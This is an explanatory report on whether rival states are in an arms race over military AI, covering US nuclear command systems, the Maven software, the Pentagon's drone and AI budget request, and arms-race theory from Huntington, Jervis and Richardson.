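# Arms races in military AI and the risk of AI-enabled attacks on military command systems

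## What military command systems do and where AI enters them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in pictures, summarise reports, rank options, write code or steer weapons. It does work that people did before or had no time to do. One worry is that rival states may race to field military AI, each accepting more risk because the other might field it first. Another is that AI may help an attacker break into the computer networks that carry warnings and orders to a rival's forces.

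It is unclear how serious either danger is. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Its list of unresolved questions includes how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyberattacks, and whether computing power will become a decisive national resource, which would influence how states race. None of the interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

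A military command system consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links through which a military receives warnings, decides and gives orders. *NDP 6*, a US Navy doctrine publication, describes how commanders use such a system to gather and protect information, make decisions and coordinate forces. It emphasizes speed on the grounds that a commander who makes and carries out sound decisions faster than the adversary gains the advantage. That emphasis explains much of AI's appeal to armed forces.

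### One warning, from sensor to order

The clearest case is the part of a command system that serves nuclear forces, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A long-range missile fired at the United States can arrive in less than thirty minutes, and everything described below has to happen within that time.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect a missile's heat within minutes of launch, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

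The reports go to warning centres. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the process into four steps. Surveillance covers detection and reporting. In correlation, staff and computers combine the sensor data with intelligence on other possibly hostile events. In the warning step, staff speak to the sensor sites to check what the automated displays show. Assessment is a judgement of how likely an attack is to be under way. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, is partly responsible for that judgement.

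Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, can be used to check each other, because a fault that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other at the same time. Sources differ on how strict this check is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The US Department of Defense describes the second source more loosely, as helping to clarify the situation. A strict two-sensor rule prevents a single faulty sensor from raising an alert, whereas under the looser description the people on duty have to catch the error.

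The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment on an emergency conference call. Advisers may speak, but only the President can authorise a nuclear strike. If the President does, command centres send a coded order to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so the Navy broadcasts to submarines continuously at very low frequencies from about ten fixed sites. Aircraft stand ready to relay orders if an attack destroys the ground stations. The military also keeps a converted Boeing 747 ready to take off within minutes as a flying command post.

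The overall system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, which successive governments added over decades. Most of these component systems also serve conventional forces. Members of Congress have asked whether the overall system could keep working under cyberattack.

Other nuclear command systems must do the same things as the American one, but states organise them differently. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia has a similarly vast system from the Cold War, whereas China has a simpler one with less old hardware to work around and can install new technology faster. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. This requires less infrastructure but raises the concern that one failure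 could disable much of the system.

### Five functions and the always/never demand

The Pentagon sorts the work of the nuclear command system into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy explain as follows:

- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on friendly forces, adversaries and events of interest. Satellites, radars and warning centres belong here.
- Planning is the preparation and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons and other forces, so that a President under pressure can choose among worked-out options.
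- Decision-making is the review and consultation that takes place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons, e.g. the emergency conference call.
- Force direction is the carrying out of the decision, including orders to stop an operation or disable a weapon.
- Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

In a crisis, they add, these functions become hard to separate as people rush to reconcile conflicting reports. Launching weapons is only a small part of what the system does. A nuclear command system can fail badly in ways that don't involve a launch order, for instance by giving leaders false information about what is happening.

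The same two demands apply to all five functions. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no nuclear weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement and note that its two halves conflict. Backup transmitters and spare command posts make a genuine order more likely to get through after an attack, but each is also another place where a false order could enter. Codes and cross-checks keep false orders out but can delay genuine ones when minutes count. Warning involves the same tradeoff, because waiting for a second sensor reduces false alarms but takes time.

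The US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. The promise therefore covers the warnings and analysis on which a President would rely, as well as launch orders.

### Four military uses of AI

Armed forces use AI well beyond nuclear matters. Its uses can be grouped into intelligence analysis, decision support, autonomous weapons and cyber operations, though a single product can belong to two groups.

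The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Maven, began with intelligence analysis, because sensors collect far more than analysts can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir builds for the US military, uses computer-vision models to recognise objects in satellite or drone video. The models draw a yellow box around possible targets, and analysts confirm or reject the label. Maven also handles about 6 million pages of text a day by the Pentagon's count, Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

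The next step is decision support, which helps users decide how to respond to what has been detected. In Pentagon demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. The software can propose and rank the options. With large language models, which read and write ordinary text, users can also ask questions about the data in plain English and generate draft courses of action.

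The United States has used Maven heavily in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official speaking at a conference credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official at the conference said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

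These figures come from the programme's owners and measure pace, not whether the targets were the right ones. On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish what part, if any, the software played in choosing the target.

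The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from an assessment that CSIS quotes. According to that assessment, a US Army corps with a targeting staff of roughly 20 in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The comparison may overstate the gain because it sets an exercise against a real campaign, but with a hundredfold difference in staff, the gain could be much smaller than claimed and still be large.

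*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, describes Maven as command-and-control software and as the US military's primary AI operating system. Such tools make AI part of the command system that an enemy would want to attack.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. With decision support, a human makes the last choice, though the same image-recognition software could serve either purpose. Such autonomy is partly old. In a 2024 United Nations report, the US government argued that many weapon platforms already in common use involve minimal human interaction. The current dispute is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, whose model Claude has supplied Maven's language functions, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted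 Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and in mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted terms allowing "any lawful use", labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon wanted no such limits in the contract, but not that a language model now picks targets and fires at them unsupervised.

The remaining group is cyber operations, the use of computers to spy on, disrupt or take over another party's systems. Here AI helps people break into networks or keep others out. In the talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, described AI tools that already let attackers identify targets faster, process large amounts of data without human help and find weaknesses sooner. He presented this as fact but named no particular operation. He also said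 that as nuclear command systems are modernised and more of their parts become digital, attackers have more places to probe, and any AI inside these systems brings its own weaknesses.

### How a cyber operation unfolds

Hacking is a sequence of steps, which matters for judging what AI could change. The *Cyber Threat Framework* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has four stages: preparation, engagement, presence, and effect or consequence. In these stages, the attacker finds a target, gets in, moves through the network and produces an effect.

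During preparation, before gaining any access, the attacker chooses an aim, studies possible victims and builds or acquires tools. Most of Reiner's examples of AI assistance belong to this stage.

Engagement is the attempt to get in. The attacker may trick a person into opening a harmful file or exploit a flaw in a program. The most valuable flaw is a zero-day, which the defender does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Some operations stop at this stage, because an attacker can temporarily disrupt a service from outside, e.g. by flooding it with traffic. In other operations, *ODNI Common Cyber Threat Framework*, an article in Small Wars Journal, places the boundary between engagement and presence at the break-in.

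Presence covers what an intruder does once inside a network. The first computer reached is often not the target, so the intruder hides, secures a way to return and extends access from machine to machine. In a military network, this could mean starting from an office computer and looking for a route to the systems that carry warnings or orders. Whether such a route exists depends on how well the defender has separated the networks.

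Spying and disruption differ only in the last stage. ODNI's *Common Cyber Threat Framework* (2017) distinguishes extracting data from altering it, denying access to it, or destroying data, software or equipment. A spy copies a radar's reports and leaves the radar working, while a saboteur delays the reports, changes them or cuts them off. Because the two may have taken the same steps until then, a defender who discovers an intruder in the presence stage often cannot tell a spy from a saboteur. An intruder who gained access for spying can also use it for disruption later, if their government changes its mind.

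Forms of disruption also differ in how easily a defender notices them. Staff will soon see that a radar feed has gone dead and can turn to another sensor, but they may not notice that a working feed carries false data. A nuclear command system must always deliver an authorised order, and a cut link puts that at risk. False data could do so too, by hiding a real attack. It could also make leaders believe an attack is under way when none is, and lead them to authorise a launch. Safeguards against unauthorised use would not stop that launch, because the order would be authorised.

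## What counts as an arms race, and whether military AI is one

Scholars of war use the term "arms race" more narrowly than journalists, who apply it to almost any contest over weapons. *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, defines it as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. "Progressive" excludes a single large purchase, "competitive" excludes a build-up that would have gone ahead whatever the other side did, and "peacetime" excludes mobilisation by countries already at war.

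Later researchers needed a countable measure to compare many cases. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, 2005) recorded an arms race between two states with a long hostile relationship when both raised their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years running. Other scholars, among them Susan Sample in the 1990s, instead compared each state's growth with its own past average. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but these measures all require the build-up to be mutual, simultaneous and abnormally fast. They can't show why a state is arming, so researchers still have to read what its government said and planned.

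Huntington also distinguished quantitative races, in which rivals build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace them with better kinds. Competition in military AI is mostly qualitative, which makes it hard to measure. An army that cuts its tank orders to pay for drone software may change a great deal while its total spending stays flat. This report therefore defines an arms race as a competition in which rivals increase or improve their weapons unusually fast, each largely in response to the other.

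That still leaves out much of military AI. A navy that replaces a thirty-year-old radar with one that uses image recognition may simply be modernising, with no particular rival in mind. Armed forces also compete to adopt technology that companies developed for civilian customers. The side that uses this technology well gains the advantage, even if both can buy it.

The contest to build the most capable general-purpose AI is a separate case, because companies run it and mostly pay for it. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, distinguishes this race from races to spread AI through the economy and to find applications for it. She reports that large US technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, while private investment in defence of all kinds came to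 over $48 billion. Training a bigger model to win customers isn't in itself arming against China, but the contest still matters to armed forces because a model built for office work can end up in a targeting system, as Anthropic's Claude did in Maven.

### The $54.6 billion request

The most striking evidence for an arms race is the Pentagon's budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The office received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

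The roughly 240-fold increase overstates how much faster the United States is arming. DAWG took over from Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap drones, and was small because it was a testing and coordinating office. Its old budget was only part of US spending on autonomy. CDO Magazine put the previous year's request for AI and autonomy across the Pentagon at $13.4 billion. Outside the annual budget, the law that President Trump signed in July 2025 included $15 billion to bring low-cost weapons into production, including $1.4 billion for the small-drone industry, Janes reports. Compared with those sums, the 2027 request is still a very large increase, but several-fold rather than 240-fold.

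Nor would all of it buy AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of the money, though it files the sum under another name, the Drone Dominance Program:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

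The only category whose name indicates AI is "collaborative autonomy", in which machines coordinate with one another, and it makes up about 8% of the total. Some of the drones will carry software that recognises and follows targets. Others will be flown by a pilot over a radio link, so they are weapons but hardly count as AI. No one can work out the proportion of each from the published categories.

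Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion depends on a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by simple majority. Officials presented it as a one-time investment. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* notes that DAWG could take up to five years to commit the funds. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is a little under $11 billion a year.

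Congress has not enacted it. The House passed a defence authorisation bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026), but Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran. The House also approved a budget resolution with room for just $60 billion of defence reconciliation money, meant largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG through the ordinary budget, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences.

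After the November elections, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, Trump urged the Senate to move "immediately" on the full $350 billion. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, suggested in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* that a package with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects. The government was meanwhile running on stopgap funding, with a shutdown deadline of December 11.

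Some of the resistance is about budgeting more than drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money gives industry no reason to build factories. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds. So DAWG's $54.6 billion is a poor measure of what the United States is spending, though it is good evidence of what the administration wants.

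Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones and autonomous systems. A military that did this would be racing in Huntington's qualitative sense even if its total budget didn't grow.

### Whether AI is still 1% of US defence spending

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the idea of a spending race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he called the US-China contest an "adoption competition" and said AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget.

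The figure is accurate for that year. The Department of Defense requested $848.3 billion in ordinary funds and $113.3 billion through reconciliation, according to its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, which included drones with little AI in them, was about 1.4% of the total.

The 2027 request changes this assessment, mainly because it includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which drew less attention than the drones. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists this separately from the $53.6 billion for drones. *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti based on the US budget documents, divides the $46 billion into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for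 related equipment. It also lists $2.4 billion for classified "AI deterrence" programmes and $500 million for priority projects that bring AI into military operations. FedScoop independently reports the $29.5 billion, which the Pentagon calls its AI Arsenal initiative.

AI's share depends on what is counted as AI spending. The percentages below are of the full $1.5 trillion that the administration sought for defence.

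| Counted as AI | Billion dollars | Share of request |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.1% |
| The above plus classified programmes and priority projects | 48.9 | 3.3% |
| The above plus collaborative autonomy | 53.4 | 3.6% |
| The above plus everything else requested for DAWG | 103.5 | 6.9% |

Even on the narrowest count, the request is three times Scharre's figure of 1%. But the $46 billion, like nearly all of DAWG's money, depends on reconciliation. If Congress provides none of it, the lines in the table total at most about $4 billion, or less than half a percent of the base request. Scharre's figure is therefore still accurate for what the United States has been spending, but too low for what the Pentagon now wants to spend.

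All of these numbers probably leave out some AI spending. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands buy most of their software, including AI planning tools, from the operations and maintenance accounts that also pay for training and repairs. A budget table won't label that money as AI. Lackey works for a company that sells such tools, and he wants Congress to create a dedicated budget line for them, but his account of where the money comes from doesn't depend on the merits of that proposal.

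More basically, the 1% figure is weak evidence against an arms race because it measures the size of AI spending, while definitions of an arms race concern how fast spending grows and why. Spending that takes up 1% of a budget can still double every year because a rival's is doubling too.

Scharre's stronger argument is that in past military revolutions, working out how to use a new technology mattered more than having it first or having the best version. Replicator's history supports this. Defense One reports that the programme chose drones that had persistent technical faults and connected poorly with existing command systems, and that it never obtained software able to direct large mixed swarms. Many of the products offered to it were unfinished or existed only as concepts. More money might have helped with some of this, but the Pentagon would still have had to work out what to buy and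 how to fight with it.

### What is known about China and Russia

An arms race needs at least two participants, and the evidence on Russia and China is much thinner than the evidence on the United States. A Russian news agency could itemise the Pentagon's AI budget request from published documents, but neither Russia nor China publishes anything comparable.

The most careful public estimate of China's military spending on AI dates from 2021. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This was a little under 1% of China's official defence budget at the time, a share close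 to Scharre's later figure for the United States. The estimate is based on contracts that China chose to publish, so secret programmes could make the true figure much larger.

More recent evidence shows intentions better than capabilities. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found signs of military interest in drones that recognise targets by themselves and in planning tools that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether all the systems had been built. A patent or tender shows that somebody wanted a system, but, as Replicator showed, that system may still be far from being fielded.

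China's total military spending is better documented, though foreign estimates exceed the official figures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2025) estimated that it grew by 7.0% in 2024, against 5.7% for the United States. Neither country reached the 8% that Gibler and his co-authors required. China's growth has also been steady for decades, so it is hard to describe as abnormal by the country's own standards. Spending could still be shifting quickly towards AI within these totals.

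The same institute estimated that Russia's military spending rose 38% in 2024, which is an abnormal increase. But Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, and Huntington's definition excludes wartime mobilisation.

The evidence on Russian AI comes largely from the battlefield, and often from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The agency said the drone can search for and select targets on its own, using a commercial Nvidia computer module. It showed components from captured wreckage, which is harder to fake than a press release. Outsiders have no way to check how often the drones pick the right target.

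### Testing the case for a race

The United States and China each cite the other as a reason to arm, as the mutual criterion requires. In its 2026 budget overview, the Pentagon justified its request partly by the need to "combat China’s unprecedented military buildup", and it started Replicator to counter China's larger numbers. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of provoking competition among major powers and raising its military spending. It also stated that military use of AI was accelerating.

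Governments also have reasons other than fear to name a rival, such as winning support for a budget. China is also only one influence on US plans. The Senate committee names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, and cites lessons from US operations in 2026. Some of the enthusiasm for drones would exist without China, because armies around the world have seen what drones did in Ukraine.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a 2026 paper by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, treats learning from smaller wars as part of the arms race. It argues that these wars show which AI systems work, that the results spread, and that major powers speed up their own programmes in response. It says that arms race dynamics are "already observable" and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. A war in one place could plausibly speed up weapons programmes in another in this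 way. But states that copy a useful weapon may be doing what armies have always done. Calling it a race would also require evidence that they are copying unusually fast, and because of each other.

The clearest example of move and countermove comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine has fitted some of its drones with cameras and computers that let them lock onto a target and finish the attack without the link. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies now help produce AI-powered drones. Ukraine says that a human confirms every strike, but Späth doubts that this will last, because waiting for confirmation takes time and a jammed drone cannot receive it. One side's measure leads directly and quickly to the other's, as is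 supposed to happen in an arms race, except that the two countries are already at war.

Späth's subtitle, *The Race That Isn't One*, overstates his scepticism. He rejects the idea that all states are following the same path at different speeds. He thinks most countries cannot build every layer of AI technology themselves and don't need to, because freely available models have tended to catch up with the best ones within months. But he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and says the most capable models, computing power and talent help decide who dominates. His observation about models catching up counts against this claim. If a lead lasts only months, coming first is worth less than the phrase implies, unless a state can do something irreversible in that time.

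Scharre warns of an "arms race in speed", in which each military hands more decisions to machines because it fears being slower than an opponent that has done so. Such a race could require very little money, so budget figures would not show it. He notes that it would also be hard to observe, because people can count aircraft and tanks but cannot readily tell whose swarming algorithm is better.

The US-China competition in military AI has the rivalry and stated motives of an arms race. It also has a sharp acceleration on the US side, if Congress funds it, but evidence that China is accelerating abnormally at the same time is lacking. By the strict measures, an arms race has therefore not been shown, though it can't be ruled out, because the Chinese figures that could settle the question are secret. The US side of the contest to adopt AI is well documented. In June 2026 the White House directed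 the whole national security establishment to speed up its use of AI, without asking Congress for a dedicated line of funding for the software.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

The White House titled its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race*, although researchers have not settled on whether to call it a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had argued that such language is risky even if no race is under way. A government that hears its rival speak of winning may conclude that the rival is preparing to dominate it, and speed up its own work. People who believe they are in a race also have less patience for safety work and for talks with the other side. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prefer that leaders describe AI as a shared project with benefits for all.

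Their paper is an argument about what could happen and does not measure how much any speech or document changed another state's plans. There is a precedent from the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap turned out not to exist, but the United States still expanded its missile force quickly.

Some present-day observations also fit the argument. Späth thinks the image of a single race has led most states to chase frontier models they cannot hope to build, when they would do better to manage their dependence on others. Bego expects distrust between countries to grow as AI companies tie themselves more closely to their own governments. Those companies also have an interest in talk of a race, because it gives governments a good reason to sign contracts quickly. Lackey observes that investors have put large sums into defence technology,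 and that most of these firms need government contracts to earn the money back.

Rhetoric probably matters more when the two sides can see less of what the other is doing. Ukraine put target-tracking computers into its drones because the drones were losing their signal, not because of a slogan. The United States and China don't see each other's weapons tested daily in combat, and Chinese spending on military AI is mostly hidden. Each government has to infer what the other is doing partly from what it says, so it can mistake a boast meant for voters or investors for evidence.

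## Why rival states arm against each other

Two governments can arm against each other even when each wants only to keep what it has. The usual explanation is the security dilemma. As Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its own shipping also gains the means to cut off its neighbour's, and no higher authority can guarantee that it won't. So the neighbour builds ships as well. The first state, knowing that its own intentions were peaceful, may read those ships as a sign of hostility and build more.

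US Secretary of State Dean Acheson showed this misreading at a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, when he agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was aggressive. According to Jervis, British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. A government that understands the security dilemma may still not know which kind of rival it faces.

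### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into relative cost and the benefit of striking first. If a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with fifty cents of defences, each reply is smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the competition dies down. If whoever strikes first in a crisis gains a lot, even a government that wants peace may decide not to wait.

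The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A line of forts cannot invade anybody. If such a difference is visible, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. The two variables combine as follows:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states must arm like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
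| States can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; purchases give warning | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attack was stronger, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Even a war doesn't always settle which is stronger. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies cast doubt on this.

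Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states do not always do worse as attack gets easier. When attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and do comparatively little damage. The worst case, he argues, is between strong attack and strong defense, where states need large forces to deter an attack and any wars are long and destructive. If he is right, a technology that helps defenders could leave everyone worse off unless it helps them a lot.

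Military AI can aid both attack and defence. Image-recognition software helps defenders' drones destroy advancing tanks, and it also helps the advancing army destroy the guns in its way. A tool that finds flaws in computer code can help the code's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

It is clearer that offensive and defensive military AI are hard to tell apart. Jervis offers two rough tests for distinguishing weapons. Arms that cannot move into enemy territory are defensive, and arms that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. But mobility depends on the vehicle, and an engineer can copy the same software from an air-defence gun to a bomber. The surprise test works better. It would class a stock of zero-days as offensive, because a zero-day loses most of its value once the victim learns of it. But for the same reason, no state will show its stock to a rival, so the test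 cannot reassure anyone.

Rival states can't easily use inspections to check each other's military AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs installations that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are intertwined and often work identically, so an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to know what it was doing. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone". Satellites can count missile silos, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are planning air strikes or answering customer complaints.

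In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what to do. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is the hurry, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on racing states being open with each other, but the security dilemma gives them a strong reason not to be, because openness shows a rival what to target.

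### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned the cycle of fear and response into two equations. Let x and y be the arms of two states. Their rates of change are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each has three terms:

- ky is the reaction to the rival. The larger k is, the more the first state adds for each unit of arms the second one holds; l does the same for the second state.
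- −ax is "fatigue". Arms cost money, so the more a state already has, the harder it is to add to them. For the second state this is −by.
- g and h are "grievances", the constant push to arm that would exist even if the rival had no weapons at all.

Suppose the two states are identical, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, and both start with no arms. If k = l = 0.9, growth stops at x = 10, where 0.9x − x + 1 = 0. If k = l = 1.1, reaction outweighs fatigue at every level, so growth never stops.

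| Time | Arms of each state, k = l = 0.9 | Arms of each state, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if ab is smaller. The grievances, g and h, are not part of that condition. Halving them in the first case would halve the resting level to 5, but in the second case it would only delay the growth. The table also shows that a runaway race is hard to recognise early, when the two columns differ by about a tenth.

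Richardson checked the model against the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when its equations are unstable. Caruso and Xiang, in *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, still say the model predicted the race of 1909 to 1914 well. Jervis finds the fit unsurprising, because governments that think attack is stronger than defense react sharply to every increase by the other side, which means a high k in Richardson's model.

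The test was also an easy one because it used seven years of data from the conflict that had prompted Richardson to write the equations. The equations did less well in later tests. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reports that most surveys of the field find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 seemed to follow the pattern, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

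One problem is that the model does not define x, which could be spending, warships or warheads. Results depend on that choice, on the exchange rate and on the other factors a researcher includes. A failed test may therefore mean that either the theory or the measure is wrong, and a researcher can keep trying versions until one works. The model would be even harder to test on military AI, because the only careful public estimate for China covers spending in 2020, and a single data point is not enough to fit an equation.

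### Arming for domestic reasons

Rising spending on both sides doesn't prove that either side is reacting to the other. Suppose that k and l are zero, so neither state reacts to its rival, but each budget creates contractors, officers and factory towns that successfully press for a bigger one. The fatigue coefficients a and b are then negative, because spending leads to further increases instead of restraining them. With a = b = −0.1, the first equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, which produces exactly the figures in the right-hand column above. Spending totals alone therefore can't show whether two governments are arming out of fear of each other or to support their own arms industries.

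Some scholars think the second picture is more accurate. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, studied how particular weapons came into being and judged the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". He thought national armaments policy follows its own imperatives. Nils Petter Gleditsch drew up a longer list of causes that includes the rival's behaviour alongside interest groups, authoritarian rule and the pull of new technology.

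The statistical evidence supports a mix of international and domestic causes. Caruso and Xiang describe a study by Benjamin Goldsmith that examined both kinds of factors together for all states from 1886 to 1989 and found that a long-lasting rivalry raises military spending. Several large studies also find that democracies spend less than other states, and one covering 157 countries from 1988 to 2006 found that presidential democracies spend more than parliamentary ones. These findings make it hard to argue that states arm only in response to an opponent, though they do not show that domestic causes generally matter more.

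Both kinds of cause affect American spending on military AI. Drone and software firms need government contracts to repay their investors, whether or not China is arming. Domestic politics can also hold arming back. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare stalled over budget procedure and the war in Iran, not because views of China had changed. An agreement with a rival would lower k but would not reduce the lobbying, and a government whose programmes mostly serve domestic interests might sign it and keep spending under another heading.

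### Three games and their remedies

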